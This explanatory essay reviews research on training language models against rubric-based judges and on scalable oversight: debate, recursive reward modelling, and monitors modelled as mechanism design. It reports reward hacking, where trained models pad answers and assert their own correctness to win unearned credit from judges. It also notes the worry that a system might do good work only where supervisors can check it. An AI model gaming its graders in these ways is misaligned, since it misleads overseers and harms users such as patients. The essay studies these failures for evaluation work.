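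Mahmoud and colleagues also had models classify 53,447 cases of unearned credit. For example, a criterion might require an answer to warn against ibuprofen in late pregnancy and suggest paracetamol instead. In 36% of the cases, the judge gave credit when only part of a criterion was met, such as the warning without the alternative. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied, such as treating a suggestion to take paracetamol as a warning against ibuprofen. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic, such as advice to be careful with medicines. GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, gave unearned credit about a seventh as often as GPT-4o mini, but its errors fell into these three categories in nearly the same proportions.

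Running three leading models as reference judges costs a lot, so the paper proposes a cheaper sign of when to stop training. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates the probability the same model assigns to those answers when given only the question. This probability rises as the model learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the reference judges' score, while GPT-4o mini's own score gave no reason to stop. But the measure only shows how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

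### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the reference judges to compare the untrained medical model's answers with those of the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's marks. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

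| Average rating | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers, whether people or models, can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. A model can therefore raise its score by saying more. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

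Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training on GPT-4o mini's marks and by 0.95 after training on those of GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. (The table, which averages all three reference judges, shows a fall of 1.02 for GPT-OSS-120B.) In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

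On HealthBench questions, the same medical model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects there are consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Those rubrics could explain smaller changes in the rubric scores but not in the ratings, because the model had trained on other rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings saw none. The smaller drop in ratings must come from the questions or from how the model answered them. One-sided rubrics plausibly lead to worse answers, but the evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Training the same model on rubrics with more criteria about faults would test the link directly.

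### How minor merits outweigh a dangerous omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to a different part of the method, the adding up of points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the usual score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the recurring criteria that physicians had agreed on, which measure whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

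One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which rules out a referral so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. When models judged pairs of medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

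For example, in an invented rubric for the same message, the first criterion matters most because a fever in a baby under three months can be the only sign of a serious infection.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's age | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 4 | Yes | Yes |
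| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends regular feeds | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends light clothing | 4 | No | Yes |
| Score | 30 points | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The long answer scores higher even though it could lead the parents of a six-week-old to stay at home. Raising the first weight to 15 would put the short answer ahead, but three more minor criteria would put the long answer ahead again. Similarly, a letter to the sales manager could make up the points lost for a missing deadline with several paragraphs of correct but general law.

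Minor merits are also easier to learn. A model that seldom recognises an emergency can still add a line about clothing to every answer, and the rubric rewards that line whether or not the rest is right. The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer changed the score by about 1 point, so the scores barely reflected either fault. Any developer can run this test before paying for a training run.

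### Grouping criteria so that a serious failure counts

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model also writes a failure condition for each group, such as delaying urgent care, and an answer that meets this condition gets no points for that group.

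In the invented rubric, the first three criteria could form a group about seeking care, worth 18 points, and the last three could form a group about home care, worth 12. With this grouping, the short answer still scores 0.60, but the long one drops to 12/30, or 0.40.

Grouping also changes how much the model gains from each improvement. Suppose its answers advise urgent care 20% of the time and meet each of the other two criteria in that group 90% of the time, independently. Under a plain sum, advising urgent care more often raises the expected score 2.5 times as fast as asking about age more often, because the weights are 10 and 4. With grouping, it raises the score 4.5 times as fast, because the model usually loses the other points when the urgent advice is missing.

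The researchers compared this reward with several others, each over three training runs.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
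| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights hardly helped, so neither length nor badly chosen weights can explain most of the loss. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But a single overall mark, the implicit method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, did as well as ProRubric without anyone regrouping or rewriting the criteria. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from not scoring each criterion separately, and the all-or-nothing rule adds little.

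ProRubric's appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can gain points by completing an easy group while failing a vital one. If home care were worth 20 points in the invented rubric and seeking care 18, the dangerous answer would again score higher. A safer rule would give no credit to an answer that omits the urgent advice.

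Another experiment in the paper helps reconcile its explanation with that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed what rubrics omit. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness by 8 points, from 26.0 to 34.2. Switching from the sum to an overall mark had raised it by 11. Both changes together raised it by 18, to 44.1, compared with the 28 points lost in training. This suggests that omitting criteria and summing points each caused a substantial part of the loss. The experiment probably overstates the effect of omitted criteria, because the added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the appropriateness score.

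The best medical result came from a model trained to imitate a collection of answers, each the best of six attempts according to its rubric. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on coverage. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because another model may have written better answers than Qwen3-4B could. Imitation also lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points. But choosing the best of six finished answers gives a rubric's flaws far less influence than hundreds of rounds of training against it, so a rubric that fails as a training target can still be good enough to select examples.

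### Can other models tell that the answers got worse?

The judges that detected these declines are language models, and leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The researchers still had several reasons to trust the divergence.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on GPT-4o mini's marks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark test answers every 20 steps. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's score for it rose to 72%. If Sonnet is always stricter by the same amount, that could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why Sonnet's fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

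As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change along with the answers. If Sonnet unfairly disliked long answers, for example, it would mark the model down more and more as the answers grew. The researchers therefore also looked at the answers themselves and found problems that a reader can confirm without trusting any judge. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran up to the length limit.

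Mahmoud and colleagues counted credit as unearned only if all three reference judges rejected it, which makes their figures conservative. Their medical models' scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also followed the reference judges' scores closely, but GPT-4.1 did the HealthBench marking. They checked the reference judges against experts' marks for answers from older GPT-4 models, not for the long answers that training produced. The experiments with an artificial bonus avoid this problem because Wang and colleagues knew the cause of the divergence. The experiments show that reward hacking can produce such a pattern, but not that it did in the other studies.

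In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges from different companies measured a drop in appropriateness in medicine, but the size of the drop varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other, measured a drop of 28 points, while Doubao-lite, from the same model family as the training judge, measured a drop of 8.

In science, the judges without a rubric disagreed even about whether training had improved the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 99% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the disagreement to how each judge weighed completeness against length, with DeepSeek favoring completeness. Adding more judges can't resolve this, because the right balance depends on what the reader needs. In medicine, the evidence that training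 made the answers worse is fairly strong, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The most useful next test would be to have doctors compare the trained and untrained models' answers, which neither study did.

### Repairing the rubric and the judge

Yang and colleagues also tested removing a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria from the reward at each training step, and scoring all 16 answers on the rest. Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well organised", so a model can learn one template that earns those points on every question. Random removal makes the reward for such a template unreliable, but an answer that is better in many respects still tends to score higher whichever criteria remain.

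With half of the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from Sonnet over the last third of training was 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. In medicine, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. Removing 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score in medicine than removing none. Each result comes from a single training run.

Random removal slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, 10 points above the late average with random removal. A developer with a trustworthy second judge would therefore do better to stop ordinary training at its peak, and random removal is most useful when there is no such judge.

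Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and the program independently removes each half of the time, both disappear in only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together. Neither version can help with a requirement that nobody wrote down or change which answers the rubric favours on average.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for requirements missing from a rubric before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric and still fail the user. If the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate check confirms a serious defect, the system revises the rubric until the answer loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. It repeats this for up to seven rounds. In one case, the rubric asked only for the capital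 of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked where the answer placed Paris.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. When the system revised rubrics in response to answers that didn't try to exploit them, the figure was 72.8%, so most of the gain depended on the deliberate attacks. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

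The nine sets of test pairs covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and safety, but none was specifically about medicine or law. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubrics, so a gap in its knowledge can affect all three steps. RubricArmor scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets, and accepts a repair if the faulty answer now fails at least one criterion. In a rubric with 20 criteria, a dangerous error might then lower the score by only 5 percentage points.

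A judge can also give credit to an answer that merely claims to meet the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science rubrics. The model first learned to copy answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric, and then trained on rubric scores. By the end, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for containing references to the rubric or statements about their own correctness or structure. When the same judge marked the flagged answers again, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

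A second model was prepared differently for the same training. It wrote its own answers, and at each point the larger model, again given the rubric, showed it which words were likely to come next. After regrading, the second model's average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search had flagged just 1.7% of its answers, so regrading couldn't have lowered the average by more than 0.017. The regrading shows that the second model seldom used this shortcut, but it doesn't test for others.

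For their final comparison, Wang, Shi and colleagues required GPT-4o mini to quote the passage that supported its verdict on each criterion about content, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. The same check would have exposed the sentence that GPT-5 invented in the test of legal citations. It should help most when a judge credits something the answer never states, but a judge can still quote a passage that is on topic and doesn't meet the criterion. The researchers used quotations only to evaluate finished models, so nobody yet knows how well the rule would work as part of a training reward. A model trained against it might learn to repeat the wording of likely criteria in sentences that are easy to quote, whether or not they are true.

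## The argument that constructed checks take AI beyond human reach

A specialist could have answered most of the questions in these training studies, and a panel of doctors could still settle whether the trained medical models got worse. The more ambitious hope for constructed checks is that AI will use them to learn work that no human could do or even check. "Beyond human reach" can mean several things, though, and some are much easier to achieve than others:

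- Volume: more work than people can check. Any doctor can check a discharge letter, but no hospital has enough doctors to check 50,000 a day.
- Production: work that no one person could produce. A survey of every American ruling on non-compete clauses, revised each night, would need a large team, but a lawyer could look up any entry in it.
- Recognition: work better than the best experts can recognise. Every specialist might reject a treatment plan that would have saved the patient.

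The argument that constructed checks can take AI this far has five premises:

1. If developers can check a kind of work, they can train AI to get better at it.
2. Checking the work is easier than producing it, or people can make it so.
3. AI can build checks where people have none.
4. The checks stay valid for outputs better than any their builders had seen.
5. People can vouch for the check even when they can't vouch for the output.

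If all five premises hold, developers can train AI past the best humans in any field, and everyone else can rely on the results. Recognition depends on all five, but volume doesn't depend on premise 4, because the letters don't have to be better than a doctor's.

### Getting better at whatever developers can check

Premise 1 is close to Wei's verifier's law, and people who train leading models tend to accept it. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads a team that trains OpenAI's models, says that developers could optimise models for other fields in the same way as for code and mathematics. He says law and medicine are harder because the people who build the models know less about these fields and because it is harder to tell whether an answer is right. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a developer can test at once whether a reported weakness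 is real. This is an insider's opinion, and he gives no results for law or medicine.

The premise is safe to accept only as a claim about scores. The medical models that learned to score higher on a rubric while their answers got worse did improve at what the developers checked. For the conclusion to follow, the check must also be accurate and stay accurate on the kinds of answers that training makes common. The argument therefore depends mostly on the later premises.

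### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, Leike (2023) defends premise 2 as a general principle. Buyers can choose the smartphone they prefer without being able to build one, and spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in. Finding a bug in a large program may take days, but a programmer can confirm it quickly if somebody points to the line and gives an input that triggers the fault. Leike accepts that there are exceptions (for example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption), but he thinks the principle holds for academic research.

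A standard objection from computer science is that producing an example can be easy even when no general method exists for checking candidates. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Defenders reply that the checker can reject any program that doesn't come with a proof she can follow. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes, but easy if whoever produced the number also supplies the primes. This is a good reply if the goal is only to avoid mistakes, but a poor one if the goal is to go beyond human reach, because a doctor who rejects every plan she can't follow will also reject any plan that is better than the ones she can understand.

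The bug example also obscures the difference between confirming a fault and confirming that there are none. Suppose 20 of 100 treatment plans contain a dangerous drug combination, and an AI critic finds 16 of them. A pharmacist can confirm each of the 16 in minutes. The critic doesn't flag the other 84 plans, but 4 of them are dangerous. To find those 4, she would have to check all 84 herself, and nobody would know there were 4 unless someone had measured how many the critic misses.

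Some faults also take years to appear, however carefully anyone looks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) distinguishes "easy" verification, where checking takes far less work than understanding, from "shaky" verification, where people can make something before they can check it. One of its examples of shaky verification is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

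So premise 2 holds for many single claims that come with evidence, such as "this drug interacts with that one" or "this case has been overruled". It is much weaker for the claims patients and clients care about most, namely that a plan is safe or that a contract has no gaps.

### Building checks where people have none

Most of the rubrics and programs that AI systems have written so far are checks that experts could have written but hadn't because of the expense. The better ones drew on existing material, such as a reference answer, a consultation transcript or an airline's rules. This approach is enough to produce more checks when the obstacle is a shortage of labour.

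To recognize what experts cannot, a check has to contain knowledge that no expert has, and records of outcomes can supply it. The breast cancer model that learned from patients' later outcomes could grade radiologists' readings, although no radiologist could have written down its criteria. A model trained on past rulings could similarly grade lawyers' forecasts.

Where no record or authority exists, AI can still write a fluent list of criteria, but nothing ensures that the criteria are right. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in an essay on how people recognise scientific progress. Scientists choose between theories partly by judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to state, let alone write into a training program. A model might learn these habits from examples of what scientists accepted, but it would also learn whatever leads them to reject a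 better idea. This is the difficulty with premise 4.

### Checks that meet something better than themselves

Chess shows how a check can stop working as the system it measures improves. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred did not always win, and about ten years later, when every serious program could beat the best humans, their grades would have meant nothing. Researchers can still rank the programs by having them play each other, because nobody has to understand a move to see which program won.

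Most professional work has no such contest. Manheim's medical example is a system that detects cancers no human can see. Suppose 1,000 scans contain 12 cancers, of which radiologists can see 10. A model that flags all 12 has two false alarms according to the radiologists' labels, so it scores worse than a model that copies the radiologists exactly. If the two missed cancers become visible a year later, rescoring would put the first model ahead, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to check.

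The history of science contains longer delays. Dwarkesh Patel recounts that when Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and was no simpler. A verifier that scored theories by their fit to known observations would have ranked Ptolemy's model higher. It took until 1838 for astronomers to measure the shift in the stars' apparent positions that the Earth's motion implies.

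Another of Patel's examples is a bigger problem for a judge that grades reasoning. In the 1840s, astronomers explained an irregularity in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and they found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated it would be. Astronomers also explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, which they named Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. The reasoning in the two arguments was about equally good, so a judge would have had to pass both or fail both.

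Patel concludes that developers can't easily train AI to make great conceptual breakthroughs. But the Neptune case also shows what a valid check of an unfamiliar idea looks like, because the astronomers who looked through the telescope didn't need to judge the mathematics. Premise 4 is plausible for checks that compare an output with the world, but not for those that compare it with what experts already think.

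### A treatment that breaks the guidelines and is right

Beta blockers came into use in the 1960s, and for about three decades medical schools taught doctors not to give them to patients with heart failure, because they weaken the heart's contractions. Large trials in the 1990s found that the drugs prolonged many of these patients' lives. If an AI system had recommended them for heart failure in 1980, the recommendation would have failed every check this approach offers. It contradicted the guideline, a panel of cardiologists would have agreed with the guideline, and an expert's rubric would have deducted points for the drug. A generated rubric would have done the same, since the model would have learned from the same textbooks.

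An AI's treatment plans are harder to check than its diagnoses. A hidden cancer grows whether or not doctors believe the diagnosis, so they eventually find out if it was right. But if doctors reject a treatment plan, nobody sees what it would have done. Manheim expects doctors to reject better plans as mistakes and never find out that they were better. Old records don't help much, because they only contain the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose to give.

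A randomised trial can evaluate the system without anyone having to recognise a good plan. If 12% of patients die within a year under ordinary care and 8% under the system's plans, a trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each patient could have a different plan, because the trial tests the system and not any single plan.

This is the best case for recognition in medicine, but it has limits. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial of plans that doctors consider dangerous, so the system could depart from accepted practice only a little at a time. A trial can also show an average benefit even when the plans harm some group of patients. A trial that takes a year can test a finished system but is too slow to guide hundreds of rounds of training, so developers would have to train on a faster substitute, such as blood pressure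 or a judge's score, and use the trial to check whether improving the substitute had actually helped patients.

### An argument that no court has accepted

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued that American law should protect a general right to privacy. New York's highest court refused to recognise one in 1902, and Georgia's recognised one in 1905. A verifier that tested legal arguments against precedent in 1903 would have rejected their argument, and that would have been correct in New York.

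Whether the privacy argument was good law depended on what each court decided, whereas beta blockers worked equally well before and after doctors accepted them. Some legal philosophers would say the argument was the better reading of the law all along, but no observation could have shown this to the judges in New York.

A trial is a contest, like a game of chess, but a human judge decides who won. An argument whose merit no expert can recognise is therefore close to useless in court, because it won't persuade the judge. The arguments worth having are ones nobody has thought of but a judge will find convincing once she reads them. Humans can recognise the strength of these arguments but can't produce them.

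Developers could use victories in court as the training signal, since nobody has to understand why an argument wins. But a lawyer can win with a sound argument or with a misleading one that the other side fails to expose, and training would reward both. A system trained this way might become better than any lawyer at persuading judges without becoming better at law.

### Using AI to help people check AI

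Premise 5 matters most to the people who have to rely on the result. A patient who can't judge a plan may still accept it if doctors can vouch for the procedure that approved it. Leike describes one way to make this possible, recursive reward modelling. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided. With its help they can judge somewhat harder tasks, which they use to train a better assistant, and so on. In legal work, an assistant might first learn to find quotations on a cited page, then help lawyers judge whether a case supports a claim, and later help them judge a whole brief.

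Each step depends on the assistant from the step before. Leike says people soon can't easily tell when to trust the assistant, because it does tasks they can't evaluate directly. A system might also learn which tasks its supervisors can check, and do good work only on those.

Leike recommends testing whether an assistant helps by planting errors and comparing evaluators who work alone with evaluators who have AI help. In an earlier experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the errors themselves, and Leike agreed that those signs could be hard to remove.

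In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and a copy of it acts as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

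| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone by stronger model | Solved alone by judge | Change in judge's macro F1 with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
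| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The Gemini result is among the strongest evidence that a judge can assess work it can't do, since the judge solved only one puzzle in eight by itself. Where debate helped, it reduced false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. The gains over a judge with no help may be smaller, because hearing only the proposer made judges more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

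Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of taking it on trust. This explanation is promising but not yet established, because it rests on just five pairs of models. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

A critic of code can supply an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can check. In law, a critic can sometimes supply something just as checkable, such as a later decision that overrules the cited case. But if the critic says only that a year is too long for a sales manager, the judge can weigh that opinion but can't check it. Elasky and colleagues describe the extension to such fields as a hypothesis. They propose testing whether a critic beats the judge before using it, but this test also requires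 answers already known to be right or wrong.

### What human judges gain from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with people. The experiments had 507 participants in all and covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

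| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but the result for single judges is less impressive than it looks. These judges began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure of their first answers would have moved them towards 50%. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 judges. If those are the counts, coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The single adviser is also a weak comparison, because the researchers told it to defend the false statement in half of the sessions.

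Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carries over to related questions that the debate didn't cover, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't significant (p = 1.0). Among model judges without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several similar judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more varied groups.

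Other formats may do better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models tried to settle their disagreement rather than win, and judges' accuracy improved by 12.9% on average. Training is a harder test than a single debate, because the debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one study from 2026 in which debate reduced reward hacking and another in which debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

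All of these experiments use questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to score the judges. They support the claim that people or weaker models can, with help, judge work that is beyond them but within reach of an expert or a test program. The claim that the help still works when no expert could have given the answer is an extrapolation.

### Oversight as mechanism design

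An assistant's aims might also differ from its users'. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this problem using mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with different interests and knowledge. In one of the paper's models, a strong system acts under the supervision of a weaker monitor. The monitor, which may have its own bias, can't identify the best action but can observe how far the strong system's aims differ from the human's.

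Suppose the action is a drug dose on a scale from 0 to 1, with every ideal dose equally likely. The human's loss is the squared difference between the dose given and the ideal one. The monitor prefers doses 0.1 too high, and the strong system either has no bias or prefers doses 0.3 too high. The model's formulas give these average losses:

| What the monitor controls | Strong system has no bias | Strong system prefers 0.3 too much |
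| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval, with a standard dose of 0.5 if it refuses | 0 | 0.090 |
| The range of doses allowed | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The strong system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls the rewards can remove the strong system's bias, but it introduces its own. If the strong system is biased less than about 9% of the time, the human does best to let the monitor only approve or refuse. Above about 12%, it is best to let the monitor control the rewards. Giving the monitor more power therefore helps only if its own bias is small compared with the bias it is meant to correct. With simple approval, the monitor accepts the biased system's doses because it also prefers high doses, even though the standard dose would be slightly better for the human (a loss of 0.083).

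Bergemann and colleagues also construct rules under which the human gets the ideal dose every time while knowing only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the strong system's bias, and the rewards cancel the reported bias. If the report is false, the rewards sometimes tempt the strong system into an extreme action. The monitor would lose more from that action than it gains from lying, so it tells the truth.

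This is an encouraging answer to premise 5, because the human vouches for the rules rather than the dose. But it assumes that the monitor estimates the strong system's bias without error. With a limit of 0.1 on the monitor's bias, the extreme dose has to exceed 1.56 on a scale that should stop at 1. An honest monitor that underestimated the strong system's bias by 0.05 would cause that overdose in 5% of patients. The paper describes itself as preliminary and its examples as deliberately stylised, so its value is in showing what people would have to know about a monitor. They would need a bound on the monitor's bias, which is hard to obtain without cases where the right answer is known.

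### AI checking AI, and the loss of experts

Catalini and colleagues doubt that people will keep the knowledge needed to vouch for anything. In their economic model, the cost of a human check is

cost = wage × time until feedback / experience

so it rises when results take longer to appear and when experts become less experienced. An AI check becomes cheaper as computing power grows. Firms will therefore substitute AI checks and report that they have verified more of their work. If the checker shares the weaknesses of the system it checks, as leading models often do, the reported figure can rise while the true quality falls.

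A small example shows the appeal and the danger of constructed checks. Suppose a hospital's AI produces 1,000 plans a day, of which 50 have serious faults. Doctors have time to check 200 plans and catch nine of the ten faults in them, so 41 faults get through, mostly in plans known to be unchecked. An AI checker reads all 1,000. Half of the 50 faults come from a misconception it shares with the AI that wrote the plans, and it misses all of those. It finds nine tenths of the rest, so about 28 faults get through. Patients are safer than before, as long as doctors don't stop looking for faults, but the remaining faults are now all in plans that the checker has approved.

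Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over the simpler versions. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop". Experienced staff meanwhile produce the corrections and labels that train their AI replacements. Practice on simulated cases could help, but the paper argues it can only bring people up to the current frontier, because AI can also learn any task that someone can simulate perfectly.

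Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, treats the two professions separately. Cao's question is whether anyone will still pay to distinguish work that rests on years of human learning from a cheap imitation. Inspection is worthwhile roughly when

g × Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably an inspection tells the two apart, Δq is the difference in their value, and c is the cost of inspecting. If g is 0.8 and an inspection costs $400, it pays only when at least $500 is at stake.

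In medicine, harm to patients keeps the stakes high, and clinicians still review AI-written notes and summaries. In law, checking takes more work than it used to, but courts have raised the stakes by punishing lawyers who file invented citations. Cao warns that even these fields may lose their future experts, and cites 2025 research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. That figure covers many occupations and measures jobs, not skill, so it doesn't show that young doctors or lawyers are becoming worse at checking. Law is probably more at risk than medicine, because hospitals must give new doctors supervised practice before they can qualify as specialists, while law firms can hire fewer juniors.

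Dubois, in The Transcript Desk's interview, describes a shortage with a different cause, in which fewer people can evaluate models accurately as the models overtake most people in a field. Training more juniors would help with the shortage that Catalini and colleagues describe, but not with evaluating work beyond the best seniors' abilities.

### How far the argument gets in medicine and in law

| Beyond human reach in | Medicine | Law |
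| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Yes, for routine work, if doctors check samples and follow up outcomes | Yes, for citations and required terms; less so for judgements about the facts |
| Production | Yes, where specialists can check the parts and how they interact | Yes, and probably the most useful kind |
| Recognition | Possible but slow, through trials of whole systems | Only for forecasts of what courts will do |

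The argument is easiest to defend for volume, because people can vouch for a large body of work by checking a random sample. If doctors examine 300 discharge letters and find no dangerous error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 letters contains one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to examine about 30,000 letters and find no dangerous error in any of them. Sampling therefore suits common, moderate harms better than rare, fatal ones. The doctors also have to sample again whenever the AI system or the hospital's patients change. Lawyers can sample contracts in the same way, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is defective.

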